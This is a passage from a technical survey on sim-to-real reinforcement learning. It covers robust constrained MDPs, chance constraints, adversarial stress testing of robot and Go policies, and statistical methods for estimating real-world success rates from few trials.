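Simpler remedies failed on the car. Cutting the training budget to 7.5 or 0 reduced the real cost, but not enough. With a budget of 0, the Lagrange multiplier can only rise, because cost is never below the budget, and training did not find a policy that met the limit even in simulation. A tighter budget also imposes the same extra caution everywhere, including in states where the simulator is accurate. In a simulated version of the car task, widening the range of throttle strengths from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomization safe.

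The ensemble can be small. As and colleagues varied n from 1 to 128 on three simulated tasks, and with eight or more simulators the cost stayed within the budget on all of them. Larger ensembles hardly changed the return, and up to 32 simulators added little training time. (With n = 1 there is no disagreement, and SPiDR reduces to domain randomization.)

The simulated tests also covered errors shared by all the training simulators, because some properties were the same in every training simulator but different in the test. On one task the length of a balanced pole changed, and on the race-car task the training simulators left out the forces between tyre and ground. SPiDR met the budget on all six tasks and domain randomization met it on none. On the race car, SPiDR was the only method that met it. The pole-balancing task suggests a possible explanation. There, disagreement between the simulators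 grew with the force of the action and peaked when the pole was upright, its least stable position. A penalty on disagreement therefore discourages forceful actions in unstable states, where many unmodelled errors do their damage. The penalty gives no protection when an omission matters in a state where the simulators agree, as with the cart's brakes on a known floor.

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, criticize SPiDR and similar methods as too cautious when the range of possible dynamics is wide. Their policy starts out cautious on the real machine and takes more risk as its estimate of the hidden parameters improves. To allow this, they train it to predict the whole distribution of future cost instead of only the average.

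### Worst cases for reward and for cost

A robust constrained MDP applies the worst-case objective to both quantities:

max_π min_{φ∈U} J(π, φ) subject to max_{φ∈U} C(π, φ) ≤ B.

This closes the loophole in the averaged budget, because the cart's worst-case cost at 4.85 m/s is 1.

Training is harder when reward and cost have different worst cases. Suppose a dock stands at the 2 m line and the cart's reward is the distance it slides towards it, up to 2 m. At 4.85 m/s, reward is lowest on the floor with the best grip, where the cart stops after 1.33 m, while cost is highest on the slippery floor. An ordinary constrained MDP can be solved as an ordinary MDP by merging the two signals into one, r − κc. Here, with κ = 1, the worst value of the merged signal is 1, on the slippery floor, where the reward is 2 and the cost is 1. The robust problem instead takes the worst reward from one floor and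 the worst cost from the other, which gives 1.33 − 1 = 0.33.

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can stall training. A change of policy may improve the objective under one set of dynamics and worsen the constraint under another. The two gradients can then cancel, making a poor policy look like the best one nearby. The paper proposed following only one gradient at a time and claimed to give the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy. The proof was wrong, as an erratum now at the top of the paper explains. Papers from before the correction, including *SPiDR* and *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025), cite the guarantee.

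Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) published the correction with a stronger negative result in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. In their example, a robust MDP with three states and two possible sets of dynamics, gradient descent can stay stuck near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 although another policy achieves 0.1. They also proved that deciding whether any policy meets all the limits of a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard, even with a rectangular uncertainty set, so no algorithm can do it for every problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof needs several limits. With a single limit and a rectangular set, the question is an ordinary robust MDP with cost in place of reward, which the robust Bellman equation solves.

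Positive results therefore depend on extra conditions. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, allow mixed policies, which draw one of several fixed policies at random at the start of each episode. This gives the Lagrangian the same solution as the original problem (strong duality). They could solve the problem efficiently only for one kind of uncertainty, in which the environment follows the simulator with probability 1 − β and otherwise jumps to the worst state. They also assume a fail state that is the worst outcome for the reward and for every limit, so the same worst case applies to all of them. The problem then reduces to an ordinary constrained MDP with the discount factor γ(1 − β).

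In a simulated car race, lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.925 and 0.90 produced policies that met the safety limits under more changes in engine power, inertia, braking and steering. This is an unusually easy way to gain robustness, but each result is an average over only three random seeds.

*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) shows that the best policy may need to know how much of the budget is left, even with a rectangular set. The paper adds the remaining budget to the state, and its algorithm then exceeds the limit by at most ε. The number of simulated samples grows with H⁵/ε², where H is the episode length, so an episode ten times as long needs about 100,000 times as many. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) drops the multiplier, since strong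 duality may fail without mixing, and also guarantees a small violation. These papers are more useful for showing what is possible in small problems than as tools for engineers working on robots.

### Rare disasters

A robust limit on expected cost still allows accidents. For example, a mixed policy that arrives at 4.85 m/s in 35% of episodes and at 3.43 m/s in the rest meets a worst-case budget of 0.35, but it overruns in 35% of approaches on a slippery floor.

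Expected cost also treats one disaster as equal to many trifles. Suppose a wall stands at the 2 m line and the cost is the energy of the impact, as for the race car. A 20 kg cart that enters the slippery floor at 4.85 m/s hits the wall with 118 J. One such crash in a hundred runs has the same expected cost as a nudge at 0.34 m/s in every run, about 1.2 J. A chance constraint separates the two:

P( total cost in an episode > B ) ≤ δ.

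With B = 1.2 J and δ = 0.001, the nudging cart meets the constraint and the crashing cart violates it. The constraint does not limit how far the cost can exceed B in the permitted 0.1% of episodes, which is a reason to limit the cost's CVaR (its average over the worst fraction of episodes) instead. δ also applies per episode, so a cart that makes 200 stops a day and overruns in 0.1% of them has an accident about every five days.

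Sauté RL can train for such limits by adding the accumulated cost to the state and penalizing the policy once that cost exceeds the budget. In a simulated pole-balancing task, As and colleagues found that a policy trained this way without SPiDR's penalty still violated the limit when the dynamics changed, because the probability in a chance constraint is also calculated in simulation.

A zero-violation constraint allows no cost at all. Like the worst-case objective, it limits the cart to 3.43 m/s even if only one floor in a million is slippery. Kwon and colleagues note that many methods for this setting scale poorly or work only in simple environments. In training, they add a safety term to the value of each action. The term lies between −1 and 0 and is zero wherever the expected future cost is zero, so it does not change how policies that never incur a cost rank by return. However, it does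 not force the policy to be one of these, and the limit they set is on the average cost per step. At 50 steps per second, a limit of 0.001 allows an average of one unsafe step every 20 seconds, which may be acceptable for a joint near the end of its range but not for a collision. They therefore add a shield that checks actions during operation.

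## Searching for failures with adversaries

A policy can stay within its cost budget in training and still fail under conditions that training seldom produced. Running the policy in many random simulated episodes before release is a poor way to find such failures when accidents are rare. If a policy fails once in 100,000 episodes, the chance of seeing a failure in 10,000 random episodes is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10%. Yet if each episode is one stop by a cart, 50 carts that each stop 200 times a day would make 10,000 stops daily and, at that rate, have an accident about every ten days.

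Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. Its final policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing even one fall takes about 300,000 random episodes, more than the training itself took. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the policy from different stages of training. In random tests 36 of them never fell, so the tests gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

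An adversary, a program that chooses test conditions to make the policy fail, needs far fewer episodes. In RARL the adversary and the policy train together, but here the policy has finished training and stays fixed.

### Optimizing over disturbances

The basic method is falsification. It needs a simulator, the finished policy, limits on the disturbances, and a score for how close each episode came to failure. It goes as follows:

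1. Choose what to vary, such as friction, delays, pushes or the shapes of objects, and set limits.
2. Draw a batch of random settings and run the policy in each.
3. Keep the settings with the worst scores and draw the next batch close to them.
4. Repeat until the policy fails or the computing budget runs out.

The result is a specific failure that an engineer can replay, but it comes without a probability.

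Suppose the braking cart arrives at 3 m/s. On the slippery floor (μ = 0.3) it stops after 1.53 m. On the middle floor (μ = 0.6) with a brake delay of 0.2 s, it stops after 1.36 m. Both distances are within the 2 m limit, but the slippery floor and the delay together increase the stopping distance to 2.13 m. An engineer who tests one fault at a time misses this failure. If the search minimizes the distance left before the limit, each fault reduces that distance, so the search moves towards the combination. If the score records only success or failure, the search has no guidance until it finds a failure by chance.

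Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched over the shapes of objects that a robot arm handles. A person or a vision-language model marks points on an object's 3D model, the search moves those points, and a deformation method bends the surface smoothly between them. The simulator then tests the policy on each new shape from many starting positions. On 22 household objects, the search cut a grasping program's success rate by an average of 76% relative to the original shapes. Random changes to the same points, which did not build on the worst shapes found so far, cut it by 65%. The guided search therefore helped, but much of the drop came from deforming the objects at well-chosen points.

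### The most likely failure

A search for the worst score tends to return extreme conditions. Suppose the cart meets μ = 0.6 in 90% of approaches, 0.3 in 9.9% and 0.15 in 0.1%. Independently, its brakes take 0.1 s to engage in 94% of approaches, 0.2 s in 5% and 0.4 s in 1%. At 3 m/s, the longest stop is 4.26 m, with μ = 0.15 and a 0.4 s delay, but this combination occurs once in 100,000 approaches. With μ = 0.3 and a 0.2 s delay, the cart overruns by only 13 cm, but this combination occurs about once in 200 approaches, so it deserves attention first.

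Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure instead of the worst one. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where the actions a are the environment's disturbances and E is the set of failure states. The procedure trains a second reinforcement learner, the solver:

1. Define the failure states, and give a probability for every disturbance that the environment can produce at each time step, such as a pedestrian's change of speed.
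2. Let the solver choose a disturbance at each step. The simulator applies it, the tested system responds, and the simulator returns the disturbance's probability and whether a failure occurred.
3. Reward the solver with the logarithm of that probability, and subtract a penalty α if the episode ends without a failure.
4. Train the solver and keep the failing path with the highest total reward.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole path's probability, so the failing path with the highest total is the most likely one. The penalty α must be large enough that harmless paths score lower than this failure. For the cart, the most likely failure scores ln 0.00495 = −5.3, while the most common harmless approach scores −0.2 − α. If α is below about 5.1, the solver gets the highest score by never causing a failure.

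Even with a suitable penalty, the solver may never find a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a reward for likely disturbances can lead it to choose only those. Engineers often add a hint, such as a reward for reducing the distance between car and pedestrian, but a good hint is not always available. Koren and Kochenderfer used Go-Explore, an algorithm built for problems with sparse rewards, to find collisions without the hint in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

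In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Ritchie Lee applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. A variant looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which is useful for comparing a new version with the old one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars, where deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than tree search did. It proposes more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians as future work. These matter because the "most likely" collision depends on the probabilities in step 1, so if the pedestrian model is wrong, the collision ranked first may hardly ever happen.

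### From failures to a probability

A found failure does not reveal how often the policy fails. Importance sampling estimates this by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. It needs the natural probability p(x) of each condition x and a test distribution q(x) that favours dangerous conditions. It returns

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where n is the number of episodes and cᵢ is 1 if episode i failed and 0 otherwise.

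Suppose one stop in 1,000 is on a wet patch, and the cart overruns on 1% of those stops and never elsewhere. The true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. An engineer runs 10,000 episodes, half of them on wet patches, and sees 50 overruns. Each overrun has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.00001, with a standard error of about 14%. Random testing would need 5 million episodes to produce 50 overruns.

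The estimate is reliable only if the test distribution covers every kind of failure. Suppose the cart also overruns once in 100,000 dry stops, for a reason nobody suspects. The 5,000 dry episodes have a 5% chance of including such an overrun. If they include none, the estimate is about half the true rate, but a single dry overrun, with its weight of about 2, raises the estimate to about 0.0002, ten times the true rate.

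### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

A good test distribution requires some knowledge of where the policy fails, and a good policy fails too rarely to provide it. Uesato and colleagues got this knowledge from earlier versions of the same policy, which fail much more often:

1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, the stage of training and whether the episode failed.
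2. Train a network f(x) on these records to predict the probability of failure from starting condition x.
3. To find a failure, draw many starting conditions, run the final policy from the one with the highest prediction, and repeat with fresh draws until it fails.

To estimate the failure rate, they used the same network for importance sampling. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all x, which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). The program therefore draws conditions at their natural frequency and keeps each with probability √f(x). A wrong prediction makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it as long as f is never zero where a failure is possible.

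For the humanoid, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 110,000 to 33. For a simulated racing car that had to avoid walls, it fell from 1,000 to 5. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. This gain is smaller because the estimate has to cover all kinds of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure it finds.

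The method assumes that the final policy fails in the same ways as its weaker versions. A behaviour that appears late in training, as the box trick did in hide-and-seek, leaves few early examples. The predictor also covers only the starting condition, so it cannot account for a badly timed push halfway through an episode.

### Opponents that win by confusing

Some disturbances come from other agents, such as pedestrians or other robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested simulated humanoids in two-player games. The victims had trained against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The researchers froze each victim, making it part of the environment, and trained an adversary against it with ordinary reinforcement learning for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

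Gleave and colleagues tested an adversarial blocker in a game where a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversary never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed value, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary, so seeing the adversary's positions had caused the falls. Unusual behavior alone was not enough, because a blocker that lay limp won less than 1% of games.

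Policies far stronger than any human have similar weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early and won because the computer scoring rules count stones that human players would remove as dead. After they blocked this trick, a second adversary made KataGo lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. This second adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although amateurs could beat it. Training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

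Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Added examples.** KataGo's developers had added ring-shaped positions to its training, which stopped the original attack. A retrained adversary won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **An arms race.** KataGo and an adversary trained against each other in nine rounds. The final version still lost 42% of games to the last adversary at the same search depth. A new adversary with less than 5% of its compute won 81% when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.
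- **A different network.** A program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network lost 78% of games to an adapted adversary.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains that the program now evaluates most of these positions correctly but still loses to rare variants. Go is a favourable case for defence because its rules are exact and an adversary can only place stones or pass.

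### Attacks on walking robots

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked walking controllers for the four-legged robot ANYmal. In a first test, they trained an adversary to topple a simulated robot with a simple controller by pushing it with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. The adversary toppled the robot every time, while four standard push tests within the same limit did not topple it in 1,000 trials. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple it with a joystick, and three succeeded.

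Their main target was a controller from the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves. The adversary could change the commanded velocity, add an error to the robot's estimate of its tilt, and apply small forces to its feet. Within the chosen limits, none of these attacks worked alone, but every combination of two did. In simulation, one adversary turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase, then made it fall.

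The adversary's reward also mattered. When it was the negative of the robot's reward, as in RARL, the adversary made the robot walk badly but not fall. Shi and colleagues instead penalized the adversary for every step the robot stayed upright and rewarded it for tilting and shaking the robot's body and for overloading the joints.

Newer work applies such searches to other machines. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains an adversary to learn both how and when to disturb a humanoid, since a disturbance has little effect when the robot is stable. *RedVLA* (2026) tests models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. *RedPhys* (2026) covers driving, grasping and five other areas, but it tests the outputs of vision-language systems, such as a predicted action. Its failures are wrong answers that could lead to an accident, which are weaker evidence than a crash.

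### Failures that exist only in the simulator

An adversary tends to find conditions for which the simulator is too harsh, just as training tends to find policies for which it is too generous. For example, an adversary that could choose where a can lands in a basket in PhysX would soon find a position from which the engine throws the can out, and an engineer might wrongly blame the robot arm. For the same kind of reason, the driving failures that Sorokin and colleagues found with one simulator often did not recur in the others.

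The usual protection is to limit the adversary to disturbances that the real machine could meet. Shi and colleagues limited their adversary in three ways:

- **Size.** They capped the error in the tilt estimate at 3°, because the real robot's estimate was off by almost that much on a flat indoor floor.
- **Rate.** No disturbance could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in one 0.02 s step.
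- **Smoothness.** They penalized large weights in the adversary's network. Without this, its output jumped between extremes, which real estimation errors seldom do.

Goel and colleagues limited how far the marked points could move on average, and the grasping success rate still fell by 58%.

Limits on the adversary make the failures it finds plausible, but replaying them on hardware tests whether they are real. Shi and colleagues replayed their attack on the real ANYmal, using only its false commands and tilt errors because they could not reproduce the foot forces exactly. With tilt errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality, where the researchers stopped the test before it hit the ground. When they scaled the errors down to 2°, the robot stayed up in both. Scaling a disturbance down also measures how much the policy can withstand.

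Goel and colleagues 3D-printed two of their deformed plugs and tried to insert each one 40 times with a real arm, using a policy from the IndustReal framework. Success fell from 90% with the original plug to 22.5% and 55%, close to the 25% and 45% in simulation. They warn that such close agreement may not hold for other tasks. Both replays test only failures that the simulator produced. If the cart's simulator lacks the 0.2 s brake delay, a search over the three usual floors at 3 m/s finds no stopping distance longer than 1.53 m, so there is no failure to replay.

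### Retraining, and searches that find nothing

Retraining on a failure found by a search usually repairs it. Goel and colleagues retrained their policy on the original plug and one deformed plug at a time. On the real arm, success rose from 22.5% to 90% with one deformed plug and from 55% to 82.5% with the other. After retraining, the policy still succeeded with the original plug in 85% and 95% of trials. The policy had trained on all of these shapes, so the results do not show how it would handle the next shape that a search finds.

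Retraining can also weaken a policy's existing skills. When Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner only against the adversary, it lost the ability to beat a normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this loss, but with either method, a new adversary beat the retrained runner by tripping it. Shi and colleagues exposed only 5% of their simulated robots to the adversary, because a larger share can make a policy too cautious. The retrained controller followed commands about as well as before, and new adversaries could not topple it even with tilt errors of up to 5°.

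That is encouraging, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. Shi and colleagues' own adversary had failed against the original controller when given the wrong reward or only one kind of disturbance. In Tseng and colleagues' arms race, three versions of KataGo seemed to resist the adversaries trained against them, yet the last adversary beat all three. Each search also tends to settle on one kind of attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which instead collects many different adversarial settings without training an adversary.

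Unlike an adversarial search that finds no failures, random testing can put an upper bound on the failure rate. If 300,000 random episodes pass without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the policy fails in fewer than about 1 in 100,000 simulated episodes. This bound applies only to the simulator, and real trials are usually too few to reveal rare failures directly.

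## Estimating real-world performance from few real trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most robotics studies judge a policy by 20 to 40 trials on the real machine. So few trials leave a lot of uncertainty about how often a policy fails. A simulator can reduce that uncertainty, but only if someone has compared its scores with real ones.

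### What a handful of trials can establish

A policy that fails with probability p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With any higher failure rate, more than 95% of such tests would have included at least one failure.

| Trials without a failure | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 300 |
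|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 45% | 26% | 14% | 3% | 1% |

For tests that include failures, engineers can use the Clopper–Pearson interval. After k failures in n trials, its upper end is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which the probability of k or more is 2.5%. Two failures in 20 trials give an interval from 1.2% to 31.7%. Whatever the true rate is, the interval contains it in at least 95% of tests. After ten trials without a failure, its upper end is 31%, compared with 26% for a one-sided 95% bound, because the interval allows at most a 2.5% chance that the true rate lies above it, instead of 5%.

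These formulas assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the braking cart arrives at 4.85 m/s, which is too fast for one floor in three. If a new floor is chosen at random for each of ten trials, the cart has a 1.7% chance of passing them all. If one randomly chosen floor is used for all ten, the chance is 67%, because the friction never changes. Randomness in training matters in the same way. The 50 runs of SPiDR on a four-legged robot came from only five trained policies, so they are weaker evidence about the next policy the method would produce than runs from 50 separately trained policies would be.

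### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

The simplest check is to run the same policy in the simulator and in the real world. Suppose it succeeds in 90% of many thousands of simulated episodes and in 14 of 20 real trials. The estimated performance gap is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the real success rate runs from 46% to 88%, so the gap could be anywhere from 2 to 44 points.

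Choosing between policies requires less accuracy from the simulator than predicting their real scores, because a simulator that scores every policy 10 points too low still ranks them correctly. Three measures describe how well simulated and real results agree across several policies. Pearson's r is 1 if the real scores plotted against the simulated scores form a straight rising line. Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to the ranks, so it is 1 if the two orders match. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also accounts for how much misranked policies differ in real performance. For each policy, it finds the largest real difference from any other policy that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies.

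Suppose three policies have real success rates of 90%, 50% and 48%. A simulator that swaps the ranks of the last two has a ρ of 0.5, and so does one that swaps the first two. The first simulator has an MMRV of 0.013 and the second has 0.27, because picking a 50% policy over a 90% one is a far worse mistake than picking a 48% policy over a 50% one.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced this measure and SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot test setups. They fitted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping to recorded motion and put photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects. Across six policies and three kinds of task, r averaged 0.92 and the MMRV averaged 0.056. Ranking the same policies by their prediction error on recorded demonstrations gave an r of only 0.31.

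Later comparisons have been less favourable to SIMPLER. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with changes to the lighting, layout, instructions or objects, in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The average ρ was 0.40 for SIMPLER, compared with 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM, two newer simulators. Each combination of policy, task and change had only five real runs, and a random order of five policies reaches a ρ of 0.7 or more about one time in nine. Training the policies further on simulated demonstrations raised REALM's average to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator was worse at predicting which changes would hurt a policy than with none.

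The way engineers build the simulated scene also affects how closely its scores match real ones. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) simulated one two-armed robot cell twice and compared both versions with the same 200 real trials, covering five tasks and two policies. The first version had object sizes scaled with a calibration board, and separate estimates of mass and friction for each object. The second had sizes judged by eye, the physics engine's default values, and collision shapes that filled in the hollows of bowls and mugs. The average score error was 7.0 points in the first version and 17.5 in the second. The correlations were 0.90 and 0.51, but ten pairs of task and policy are too few to show that the correlations differ. The researchers' employer makes the software used for the first version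 and paid for the real trials, though an outside company ran and graded them.

Two learned simulators have even higher correlations with real results. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports an r of 0.989 across eight policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six. But a simulator can have a high r and still predict the wrong success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulator ranked three policies correctly on both tasks, with r at 0.98 and 0.99, but most of its success rates were 7 to 14 points too low. r also depends on which policies are compared. Policies that range from useless to excellent are easy to rank, but an engineer usually has to choose between similar ones.

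Most of the policies in these studies learned mainly from recordings of real robots, so they had little opportunity to exploit flaws in the simulator used to test them. The correlations may be much lower for policies trained in that simulator, and the drop after twenty simulated demonstrations is consistent with this.

### Correcting a simulated average with paired trials

A flawed simulator can still make a real estimate more precise. Suppose an engineer has measured the friction at 10,000 spots on a warehouse floor. In the simulator, the cart stops in time at 90% of them. The engineer then picks 20 of the spots at random and has the real cart stop once at each:

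| | Stops in time in simulation | Overruns in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in time in reality | 14 | 0 |
| Overruns in reality | 3 | 3 |

The real trials alone give a success rate of 14/20, or 70%. But the simulated cart stops in time at only 17 of these 20 spots, or 85%, compared with 90% over the whole floor, so the chosen spots were slightly harder than average. At those spots the simulator is too optimistic by 3/20, or 15 points, perhaps because it lacks the brake delay. Subtracting this error from the simulated average gives 90% − 15% = 75%. In general, the estimate is

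μ̂ = (1/M) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ),

where fⱼ is the simulated result at spot j, M is the number of simulated spots, and Yᵢ is the real result at each of the n paired spots. Averaged over all possible choices of the n spots, the second term is the real success rate minus the simulated one. The simulated rate cancels, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is.

The corrected estimate is more precise when simulated outcomes match real ones more closely. If M is large, its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences Y − f, divided by √n. In the example, three differences are −1 and seventeen are 0, which gives a standard error of 8 points. The 20 real results alone give a standard error of 10 points, and it would take 33 real trials to reduce that to 8. If the simulated outcomes were unrelated to the real ones, the corrected estimate would have a standard error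 of 13 points, and the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator.

Badithela and colleagues built this correction into a method called SureSim and added confidence intervals that hold for small samples. They tested two policies that pick up objects, using paired trials with 60 objects and simulated trials with hundreds more. When simulated and real scores correlated at 0.72 or 0.59, SureSim needed over 20% fewer real trials to get an interval of the same width. In a third test, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulator didn't help. More simulation helps only up to a point, because the uncertainty of the correction depends on the number of paired trials.

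SureSim's guarantee requires the real and simulated conditions to come from the same distribution. This was only approximately true in the experiments, because the real objects were mostly toy kitchen items and the extra simulated objects came from a public library. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction in a benchmark for fine manipulation.

### Betting on the next result

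Paired correction needs a simulated copy of each real trial. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use simulators that need not match the trials, or even the machine. Their estimate is a weighted average of the real results, and the simulators only influence the weights. It starts from a guess τ of the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each real trial then involves four steps:

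1. Combine the predictions of a bank of simulators into an expected score m and a variance v, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted earlier real results well.
2. Bet that the next real score will be on the same side of τ as m. The stake is λ|m − τ|/v, up to a maximum of 1, where λ is a caution factor between 0 and 1.
3. Run the trial and update an imaginary fortune, which started at 1. Multiply it by 1 plus the stake times the distance between the score and τ if the bet was right, and by 1 minus that product if it was wrong.
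4. Set τ to the average of all real scores so far, each weighted by its stake.

The stake follows the Kelly criterion, a rule from gambling for making a fortune grow as fast as possible.

Suppose the simulators predict an average score of 0.50 with a variance of 0.04, and λ is 1. If the estimate τ is 0.49, the next trial gets a stake of 0.25. If τ is 0.40, it gets the maximum of 1. New results move the estimate less when it is close to the simulators' prediction. If the true average is 0.50, this keeps noise in later trials from pulling a good estimate away. If the true average is 0.70, τ soon settles far from 0.50, nearly every stake is 1, and the result is almost the ordinary average. A simulator that is far off therefore does little harm, and one that is roughly right about the average score can help even if it models nothing else about the machine. A small simulator error is harder to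 correct, because if the true average is 0.52, the estimate may linger near 0.50.

Mahboob and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is more accurate than the ordinary average when it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it adds. For independent, equally noisy trials, no weights fixed in advance can reduce the variance, so any gain must come from how the stakes respond to the running estimate. The fortune shows whether the bets contain information. If they contained none, it would reach 20 with probability at most 5%. A growing fortune is encouraging, but it does not give the probability that the estimate is more accurate than the ordinary average.

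In one test, the task was to estimate how far from its target a small robot arm placed a bucket, and the "simulators" were made-up probability distributions with no physics. Most of the banks gave better estimates than the ordinary average, particularly in later trials, but a bank skewed towards low scores did not help. The evidence is limited because the 90 test sequences were overlapping stretches of the same 119 real trials, which also supplied the "true" value.

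They also compared betting with their own implementation of SureSim, using a simulated humanoid in place of a real one. With 50 simulated runs each, SureSim was less accurate than both betting and the ordinary average. When they gave SureSim 3,200 additional simulated runs instead of 20, it was as accurate as betting. However, SureSim is mainly meant to produce confidence intervals. The betting method produces none, so it cannot certify that a failure rate is below a limit.

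### Choosing which trained policy to deploy

Training saves many versions of a policy, called checkpoints. Once the simulated return levels off, many checkpoints score about the same in simulation but can behave differently on the real machine. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, ran 13 checkpoints of a walking policy on a real Unitree G1 humanoid stepping in place. The ranking by training reward was negatively correlated with the real ranking. Rankings from a second simulator, MuJoCo, had rank correlations below 0.25 with the real ranking, whether or not an adversary pushed the robot.

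They propose ranking the checkpoints by a pessimistic version of the MuJoCo result. Let q(s) be the share of simulated steps that the robot spends in state s, and ψ(s) the reward there. The method looks for new shares ρ(s), which also add up to 1, that

minimize Σ ρ(s) ψ(s) subject to Σ ρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k.

The number k limits how much the new shares can differ from the simulated ones. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the global minimum.

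Suppose policy A earns 0.70 on half of its steps and 0.90 on the other half, while policy B earns 0.76 and 0.80. Their averages are 0.80 and 0.78. With k = 0.25, the method gives the worse half of each policy's steps 75% of the weight. The averages fall to 0.75 and 0.77, and B moves ahead because its reward varies less.

On the real humanoid, the pessimistic ranking reached a correlation of 0.55 at the best value of k. In a second test, five checkpoints walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. With a reward for stability alone, the correlation rose from −0.3 to as much as 0.9. With the full reward, the plain simulated ranking was already perfect.

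These results come from one robot and few checkpoints. Khor and Weng have no rule for choosing k, and the figure of 0.55 comes from the value of k that looked best once the real results were known. They also state a theorem that the pessimistic ranking is never less reliable than the plain one, but the example above contradicts it. If the simulator were perfect, the plain ranking would correctly put A first and the pessimistic one would put B first. The proof treats upper bounds on two errors as if they were the errors themselves.

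The usual alternative is to try several checkpoints on the machine and keep the best, which brings back the optimistic bias of training in simulation. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70%, and each gets 20 real trials. The one that scores highest will succeed in 17 of its 20 trials on average, so its measured rate of 85% is 15 points too high. Running fresh trials with the chosen checkpoint and reporting only those removes this bias.

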